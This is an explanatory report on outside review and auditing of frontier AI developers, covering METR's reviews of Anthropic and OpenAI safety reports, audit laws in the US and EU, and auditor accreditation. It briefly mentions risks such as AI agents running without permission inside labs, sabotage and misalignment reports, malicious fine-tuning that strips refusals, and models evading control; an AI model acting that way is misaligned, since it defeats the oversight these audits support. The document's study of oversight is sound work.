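METR began its official review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement. The supplement contained the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster research. METR also had material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version of that report.

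The METR team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The team sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. METR published the review on 8 May. By then Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the February argument did not apply to it.

METR's original review assesses the report as it stood on 27 April. For the updated review, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the report by explaining that one employee never directly answered the key question, and by describing the hypothetical software improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR therefore removed one significant issue and one minor one, but kept its other criticisms and its overall judgement. It recommends that readers use the original review.

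Neither correction would strengthen the evidence. To do that, Anthropic would have had to repeat the survey as METR recommended, with more people, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". METR also suggested measures that might reveal acceleration earlier, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and research spending. These would depend less on employees' ability to guess what a model could do.

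### What the companies could block

Anthropic could have vetoed the May review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR could say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would at least have been noticeable. METR said it wanted companies in future reviews to have a right to redact but no general veto.

The terms of METR's other reviews varied:

- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, which let METR compare what the public would see with the full text.
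- In its March 2026 review of a later sabotage report, METR assessed the text of 11 February and a revised text that it received on 3 March. As in May, it published a review of each.
- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic again held a veto but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback and kept all their conclusions.

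A company's veto can make a reviewer more cautious even if the company never uses it. METR was unusually open about this kind of pressure in its assessment of the risk that AI agents might run without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR prepared the report itself instead of reviewing a company's argument, and the companies had no right to approve the final text. But any participant could withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

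METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but readers have to trust that METR would have been equally cautious about weak claims in a company's favour.

### The August 2026 report

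In November, METR also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August report. This time the disagreement was about an early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had said publicly that it had not yet reached the threshold.

According to Brinsa, the private version was less reassuring than the public one. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

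Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but the sentence missing from the public version was a material omission. The central estimate, a factor of 1.97, was below the threshold of two, and Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. The company also said publicly that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, a much smaller gap than anyone can measure reliably. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was below the threshold, whereas a reader of the private version would conclude that it might be above.

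METR reviewed the section as part of its 11-week study of research speed at Anthropic. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, but Brinsa reports that METR received more access than it expected. The review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

In both the February and August cases, Anthropic's public summary was more reassuring than the material behind it, and METR needed private documents or correspondence to see this. Neither case proves that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic gave METR the documents that revealed the difference, and a company trying to hide it would have had good reason to withhold them.

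Both reviews were also limited in scope. METR's May review did not assess the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The August report changed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons of these types, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold.

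The new wording may be a better measure of danger, but the models might have crossed the old threshold. METR's two published reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research, so neither addresses this change. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside review of its risk reports. The trust had not done so when The Next Web's article appeared.

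### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI asked for outside advice before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company cannot recall such a model or stop people from retraining it. It therefore tried to find out whether a malicious user could fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to reach the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety policy, either in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

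METR (2025) reviewed the methods for these experiments. OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of its paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers then questioned OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, related to better experiments or additional tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. These limits kept the advice practical but excluded problems that would take longer to fix. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

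METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent:

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a biology test | Fixed faults that had inflated scores, and reran all the models |
| Fine-tune the model on data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors |
| Show how biology and cybersecurity results change when the model has more computing power for each answer | Published this for one test |
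| State what money, skill and data the imagined attacker has | Defined the attacker in its paper |
| Distinguish refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
| Explain what would make a model "High" | Gave a reason for using ProtocolQA but no clear criteria |

ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not already beaten the expert baseline. If gpt-oss had passed it, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the model was below "High". The check found that the old version of the test overestimated performance, so correcting it made the models look less dangerous. Reviewers should welcome such a correction as readily as one that makes models look more dangerous.

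METR considered five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the other only partly addressed. It counted three of the 11 less urgent recommendations as implemented, so OpenAI seems to have broadly followed METR's priorities. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, compared with METR's total of eight, and may have counted the one it partly addressed.

The unresolved recommendation mattered most for judging the result. OpenAI described its decision as "a holistic process", then told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not say what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. Registering a threshold privately might stop a company's own staff from moving it, but outsiders can't check whether they did. As a compromise, METR suggested that developers update their thresholds regularly but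 share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported that the maliciously trained model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below "High". The result does not cover every possible attacker. For example, METR notes that nobody asked it to consider a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

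OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to explain how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so and says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost some of the evidence about what the review achieved.

### Joint testing by government institutes

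The international network of government institutes has held three joint testing exercises, in which members work on the same tests instead of reviewing a developer's report. Joint testing can show whether a result depends on who runs the test.

Suppose two institutes each ask the health assistant 3,000 dosage questions drawn in the same way. One finds no overdoses and the other finds 12. If the assistant behaved the same way for both, chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 2,000 times. The institutes should look for a difference in their prompts, settings or grading. AISI says the network's guidance covers comparability in both generating and scoring answers. A separate article by Singapore's institute discusses testing whole systems in realistic conditions, where evaluators have many more details to match.

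Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. When one institute produces all the answers, the others can learn whether they grade those answers differently, but not whether they would have obtained different answers themselves. It would be better for at least two institutes to run the model separately before seeing each other's results.

### Whether reviews changed decisions

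| Review | What made it possible | Main finding | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss methods | A draft paper, training details, transcripts and a meeting | Experiments needed improvement, and the danger threshold was unclear | Added training data, corrected a test and reran models, but did not publish the threshold |
| Anthropic's February report on automated research | Survey questions, internal records and correspondence | Conclusion correct, evidence inadequate | METR expected two corrections to the wording |
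| Anthropic's August report on automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but threshold plausibly crossed | Later told investors that it "may imminently meet" a similar threshold, though perhaps for other reasons |

Only the gpt-oss review clearly changed more than wording. It took place before the release, when OpenAI could still alter the experiments, and METR sent its recommendations to the researchers and to OpenAI's internal safety advisory group. There is no public evidence that the review changed the decision to release the model, and advising against release was outside METR's scope.

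The reviews may have been useful even though they didn't reverse any decisions. METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk of catastrophe was low, so it gave the company no reason to withdraw a model. None of the three reviews rejected a developer's main conclusion before release, which would have been a harder test of their influence.

Cotra reports that Anthropic warned investors about risks in November. The change in the company's tone since August is hard to interpret. METR had been studying Anthropic's data since 12 August and may have influenced the wording, but the models had also improved by then, and companies have their own legal reasons to warn investors about risks.

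Developers could publish a reply to each recommendation, which would make the effect of reviews easier to judge. OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, listing in an appendix the recommendations it had implemented and those it had not adopted. A similar list from Anthropic would show whether it intends to give employees an option lower than "under 50%" in its next survey.

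## Laws and agreements that call for outside audits

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to every review described in the previous section. Governments have also begun to call for outside checks, ranging from a voluntary promise to a yearly legal duty. The table compares a White House accord with six AI companies, an Illinois law on frontier developers, a draft federal bill, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Digital Services Act.

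| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | Federal discussion draft | EU code of practice | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is checked | Six signatories | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly EU users |
| Against what | The company's own controls | Mainly the company's own safety framework | The framework, the law and an "acceptable" level of risk | No common pass mark | The Act's duties |
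| By whom | An external auditor or evaluator | A third party | An organisation with a federal licence | A qualified external evaluator, if one can be found | A firm the platform chooses |
| Independence | Required but not defined | Required | From the whole AI industry, with details left to regulations | Required | Limits on fees, other services and length of service |
| What the public sees | Nothing required | Audit results, under the law's publication rules | The framework and combined findings, not each audit | Summaries, where needed to manage risks | The report, with redactions |
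| If the company fails | Its board should see that it fixes the problem | Penalties for breaking the law | Fines for obstruction or for breaking its own framework | The European Commission can fine it under the AI Act | It must respond, and the Commission can investigate |

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers, which a company should have: controls over its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

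The accord creates no legal duty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding", but that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord also leaves the standards to the signatories, who agreed to meet regularly to write them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not say who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points open. For example, it would not stop Anthropic from naming Accenture as its assessor, even though the two companies have a joint business group.

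The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House said that each company would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same day. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

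So the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Before accepting the job, an accountant working under ISAE 3000 would have to establish that suitable criteria existed. The gap does little harm if the auditor spends it planning, but an auditor already under contract is in a weak position to reject the client's standards as too vague.

The auditor's task has also become less clear. The accord calls for an outsider to assess whether the controls work, but the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm that monitors models every day is carrying out some of the controls itself, so it could end up assessing its own work.

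### Illinois SB 315

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits don't start until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

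Like California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law firm Akerman says neither of the other two states has a clear mechanism for checking that a developer follows its framework. In Illinois, an independent third party will check this every year. The law also has rules for giving the auditor access, keeping records and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

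An auditor can check whether a developer has followed its own framework. If the framework requires a test for biological weapons risk before every release, the auditor can compare the release and test dates. The auditor doesn't need to know how dangerous the model is to do this, so it matters less that the science of loss of control is immature.

The drawback of the Illinois law is that the company writes much of what it will be audited against. The law lists topics that the framework must address, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, but a developer can promise little on each. When Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in August 2026, it changed what such an auditor would check. A developer that promises monthly tests and misses one will look worse in an audit than a competitor that promises one test a year and runs it.

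### The federal discussion draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each company would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within a year of enactment, and then every six months.

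As in Illinois, the auditor would check that the developer obeys the law and follows its own framework. The auditor would also judge whether the framework is good enough. The draft defines the necessary level of safety as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

That criterion is broader than the one in Illinois but would do badly on the accountants' reliability test. Suppose a model is expected to save 200 lives a year by speeding up drug research, but might help someone release a pathogen that kills 100,000 people. One auditor puts the yearly chance of this at one in 10,000, which means ten expected deaths, and passes the model. Another puts it at one in 100, which means 1,000 expected deaths, and fails it. The result depends on whether the chance is above or below one in 500, and nobody can measure such a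 chance that precisely.

The draft's coverage is deliberately narrow. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also arise from a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A health assistant that mistakenly recommended overdoses to thousands of people would probably fall outside the definition, as would a biased hiring tool.

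The draft is stricter about access and omissions than any of the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer must give the auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose only narrow security and confidentiality rules, and the auditor must report any material limit on scope or access. The lead auditor must also sign a statement that the report "does not omit any material information". If the auditor later learns that a favourable finding no longer holds, a further report is due within seven days. This would help when a model changes and its audit goes out of date.

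The full reports would go to the center, and the draft exempts them from freedom of information requests. The public would see only the combined findings from many audits that the center publishes, so a hospital choosing between two developers could not learn which had done worse. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the auditors' reports.

A developer that refuses access or fails to hire an auditor could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company with $500 million in revenue that stayed in violation for a year could owe $365 million, though the richest developers could easily afford this. The draft also fines companies that break their own frameworks, but it sets no fine when a framework is found to be inadequate. Instead, the developer must say how it will respond, and the auditor must give an opinion on whether that response is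 enough. The center could order further audits, and its regulations might require some corrections.

If a catastrophe happened, victims could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection from lawsuits, few firms would agree to audit a technology that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But the immunity would also cover carelessness, so auditors' main reason to be thorough would be the threat of losing their licence.

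Timing is another problem. The draft sets no deadline for the licensing rules, so developers could have to hire a licensed auditor before any exists. The audit scheme would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, which leaves time for about four rounds of audits. The draft would also immediately stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, up to a year before the first federal audits. If courts decided that Illinois's audits regulate development, developers might for a time face no compulsory audit.

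None of this is law. The sponsors released the text in June to gather comments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes as drawn from the larger draft. The shorter bill also includes independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

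### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company sells a high-risk system, but the assessment often involves no outsider. The maker of a hiring tool checks its own product against the Act's requirements and declares that it complies, which ISO/IEC would call a first-party check. Systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features must be assessed by a notified body, an outside certifier designated by a government, if the maker has not fully applied official European standards. Medical devices and other regulated products need a notified body if existing product law requires it.

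New York City's Local Law 144 may require an employer to get an outside bias audit for a tool that its maker can approve without outside review under the EU AI Act. However, the European self-assessment covers much more, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The official standards were late, and in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

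The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, a threshold one-tenth of that in the American draft. The Act does not require outside evaluators, but companies that sign the code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to using them.

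The code lets a signatory skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks it has already found acceptable. The second is when it has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it also rewards a company for offering terms so unattractive that nobody applies.

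Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these terms. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

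### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act provides the best evidence of what happens when a law requires audits of complex technology. The European Commission's rules for the yearly audits require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use. That standard is hard to meet for a duty such as taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks. An auditor can establish whether a platform published its advertising archive on time much more easily than whether it did enough to protect teenagers' mental health.

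The Act defines independence more precisely than the other instruments. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. Fees may not depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules might still not cover a relationship like Accenture's with Anthropic, because they restrict what the auditor sells to the company, and Accenture's stake comes largely from using and recommending the company's product.

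The Big Four accounting firms carried out most of the first-round audits. Holistic AI, a specialist company, audited Wikipedia. An auditor gives a separate conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how badly a platform did, since one late report and a complete failure to protect children would both make it negative.

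Conclusions on individual duties are more informative. In the first round, X was the only one of 19 services to receive negative conclusions, from its auditor FTI, on its handling of systemic risks, where the most important duties lie. The other 18 may have complied, but there is reason to doubt it because of the criteria used. The Act often doesn't say how much is enough, and critics complained that auditors filled the gap with the platforms' own definitions. An auditor who accepts a platform's definition of a term such as "timely" will usually conclude that the platform met the requirement.

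The other main criticism is that auditors withhold conclusions. They can do so when they lack evidence, but many, including BDO in its audit of X, have done so because the Commission was already investigating. The Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a serious problem, so the audits give no conclusion on the issues where readers most need one.

A platform whose audit opinion is not fully positive has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. A bad audit does not itself lead to a fine, but the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over matters including the platform's blue checkmarks and advertising archive. The fine followed the Commission's own investigation, which began before FTI's audit.

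The reports also arrive late. The first YouTube audit covered a period ending in May 2024, but the public could not read it until that November. The Act's duties generally apply four months after designation, so the first audit of ChatGPT's search function is due around the end of 2027 and may not be public until early 2028.

### Whether mandates should wait for standards

Some of these problems support the view that lawmakers should wait. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to measure, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A premature mandate could therefore waste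 money or cause greater harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A company with a legally required certificate can cite it in court or in advertising even if the audit was shallow.

The opposing argument is that a legal deadline gives everyone involved a reason to settle the details of a standard. Few firms will train auditors or pay for research into methods until somebody has to buy an audit, and developers have little reason to agree on a demanding standard while they can do without one.

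Europe has tried both approaches. The AI Act relied on official standards to spell out its requirements for high-risk systems, so the requirements were delayed when the standards were late. The Digital Services Act went ahead without settled criteria, and the Commission adopted its detailed audit rules in October 2023, about two months after the first audit year had begun. Audits took place, and a market of auditors formed within a year. But the platforms and auditors supplied many of the missing criteria themselves, and the auditors' industry group later produced the advice to withhold conclusions. The mandate led to standards, though largely ones that suited the platforms and their auditors.

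A mandate therefore seems worth having before the science is settled, provided someone other than the companies and their auditors writes the missing criteria. The Illinois timetable leaves nearly 18 months between signature and the first audits, which is enough time to agree on how to check compliance with a framework, but probably not on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The federal draft would let each auditor propose its own methods, which the government would have to approve before granting a licence. That would encourage experiments, but developers would prefer the auditor with the least demanding approved plan, so the scheme would depend on officials who can recognise a weak plan and are willing to reject it. The White House accord gives the job of writing the criteria to the six companies whose controls the auditors will assess.

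## Accreditation: who is qualified to audit

The White House accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit the six companies that signed it. Ordinary buyers of AI audits have the same problem. Brown, of the audit firm BABL AI, feels sorry for clients because they "can't really tell who's legitimate", according to *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI. Most industries address this by accrediting auditors.

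### The chain behind one certificate

If the maker of the health assistant wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations manage AI, it applies to a certifier such as BSI. The certifier works under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Its auditors study the company's documents and then check whether staff follow them. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit in each of the first two.

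A national accreditation body checks the certifier. UKAS, the British body, does this partly by watching a certifier's auditors at work. In 2025 it was doing so in the UK, the United States, China and India. Accreditation bodies follow the standard ISO/IEC 17011, which forbids them to certify companies themselves.

Other accreditation bodies evaluate UKAS in turn. Global Accreditation Cooperation coordinates these peer evaluations. It replaced two older bodies on 1 January 2026, one covering certification and the other testing and inspection (Global Accreditation Cooperation, 2026). Members that pass the evaluation join an arrangement to accept one another's accreditations, so a hospital abroad can rely on a certificate from a British certifier.

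At the top of the chain, accreditation bodies therefore evaluate one another, much as American accounting firms used to. They all want their certificates accepted abroad, which could make them strict with a careless member or reluctant to embarrass one. Each layer is also further from the product. The foreign evaluators examine UKAS, UKAS examines the certifier, and the certifier examines the company's procedures, but none of them is required to ask the assistant any questions about doses.

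### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements the general requirements for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ones specific to certifying AI management systems (ISO, 2025). NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces many clauses from both standards in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

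On competence, each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the previous five years.

The team as a whole must also understand machine learning and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. A team leader needs experience from three earlier audits under ISO/IEC 42001. Few people had this experience when the standard came out, so three information security audits are accepted instead for up to two years after the year of publication. A leader could therefore lead an audit in 2027 without ever having audited an AI management system. An auditor could also meet all the listed requirements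 without having tested a model. That is reasonable for someone who examines procedures, but it would be a poor qualification for judging whether a model is dangerous.

The certifier must calculate the length of the audit from tables in the standard. It can divide the days among its auditors but can't reduce the total, and it must add time to evaluate how the client corrects any faults the auditors find. These rules make it harder for a certifier to win clients by offering a cheap two-day audit.

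The rules on impartiality are stricter than those for most AI evaluators. Certifiers may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out its internal audits under another name. They can point out a weakness but can't recommend a particular solution. An individual who has advised the client must generally wait two years before auditing it. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, so the standard does not remove the incentive that did so much damage in Gujarat.

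One clause requires the certifier to ask, before the audit, whether the client will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, because it is confidential. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without that information, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead. The AI companies' agreements with evaluators would benefit from a similar rule. Transluce can report how OpenAI's refusals affected its conclusions, but under this clause a certifier would have to settle access before starting.

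### How many certifiers are accredited

At least seven certifiers now hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2026), DQS (2026), Perry Johnson Registrars and LRQA have announced theirs. The others are DEKRA (*New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance*, 2025), Bureau Veritas (*ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026) and ISOQAR (Manufacturing Chemist, *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation*, 2026).

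The true number of accredited certifiers is probably higher. In 2025, UKAS named seven certifiers that were close to accreditation, including BSI, LRQA and ISOQAR. If the other four also succeeded, the total is at least 11. UKAS also had 12 more applicants at an earlier stage.

Accredited certifiers are hard to count exactly because one certifier can hold several accreditations, as IAF (2025) warns. BSI, for example, has three, from American, British and Dutch bodies. The international database of certificates may also be incomplete. DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, says in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not enforce the rule requiring certifiers to use it.

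### Laboratories and inspectors

Organisations that test products and organisations that certify management systems follow different standards, because they produce different kinds of results and can fail in different ways.

| Standard | Who follows it | A result it might produce | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Version 4.1 recommended two overdoses in 5,000 answers | A bad method produces a wrong figure |
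| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | The chatbot, as installed in this hospital, is fit for use | The inspector overlooks or misjudges a fault |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | The company manages AI as ISO/IEC 42001 requires | Staff follow the procedures only while the auditors are there |

A laboratory accredited under 17025 has to show that its methods measure what they are supposed to, state the uncertainty of its results where this matters, and compare its performance with other laboratories. Accreditation covers specified kinds of test, so it would suit an organisation that applies the dosage criterion, which involves asking questions in a fixed way and counting mistakes. Several laboratories could test the same version of the assistant, and the accreditation body could investigate any laboratory whose result was far from the rest.

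Inspection allows more expert judgement. ISO/IEC's definition covers examining something against detailed requirements or, "on the basis of professional judgement", against general ones. Inspection would therefore suit a team that examines the hospital's chatbot where nurses use it, looks for unexpected faults and decides whether the whole arrangement is acceptable.

Many organisations that test models do both kinds of work. An evaluator might seek 17025 accreditation for a standard set of virology questions and 17020 accreditation for open-ended attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The second accreditation would be harder to get right, because the accreditor would need to know what a thorough attempt looks like. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic doesn't fit either standard well. It was closer to the professional opinion an accountant gives under ISAE 3000, based on many kinds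 of evidence and considerable judgement.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. European law required a notified body to approve them, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. TÜV Rheinland examined the implants' design file and audited PIP's quality system, but the procedure didn't require it to test finished implants.

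For years, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file, and its staff hid the evidence before auditors visited. France's medical regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. In 2013, a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

Courts found it much harder to decide whether the certifier was also to blame. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or search a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they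 had evidence that a device might break the rules. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim.

A French commercial court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The audits were too narrow in scope, and they also failed within that scope. A certifier could do everything the procedure normally required without learning what was inside the implants, although patients reasonably assumed that somebody had checked. A working quality system would have kept the wrong silicone off the production line, so PIP was largely not following the system that TÜV Rheinland had approved. A wider scope would have helped only if the auditors had also stopped relying on what PIP chose to show them.

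EU law now requires notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. The rules for AI management systems are weaker, since certifiers agree the dates of ordinary audits with the client, although they may visit unannounced for reasons such as a complaint. To prevent misleading labels, the standards require every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and they bar the company from using the certifier's mark in a way that suggests the product itself has passed.

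Checking the product would often be easier for AI than it was for implants. A certifier could open an ordinary customer account under another name, ask the health assistant 3,000 questions, and compare the answers with the company's own test results. This wouldn't help with a model that a developer uses only internally. Auditors would then need something closer to Schmitt's invoices, such as records of computing power.

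### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. The usual model for such a body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects finished audits, and can fine auditors or bar them from the work.

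An accreditation body's main sanction is to withdraw accreditation. For example, UKAS's *Organisations under sanction*, a public list updated weekly, records that a British testing laboratory lost its accreditation on 6 October 2026. Where accreditation is voluntary, a firm that loses it can keep working, whereas a PCAOB-style regulator could bar a bad auditor from practising.

There is some evidence that reviewing finished AI audits is useful. New York's comptroller reviewed published audits of hiring tools and found potential problems that the city's own department had missed. Frontier AI audits would be easier to review in one respect, because there are so few developers that an inspector could read every audit instead of a sample.

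A regulator could also have a better source of income than an accreditation body. Accreditation bodies charge fees to the certifiers they examine, which creates the same problem as auditors being paid by the companies they audit. The PCAOB gets most of its money from listed companies and brokers, not from the audit firms it oversees.

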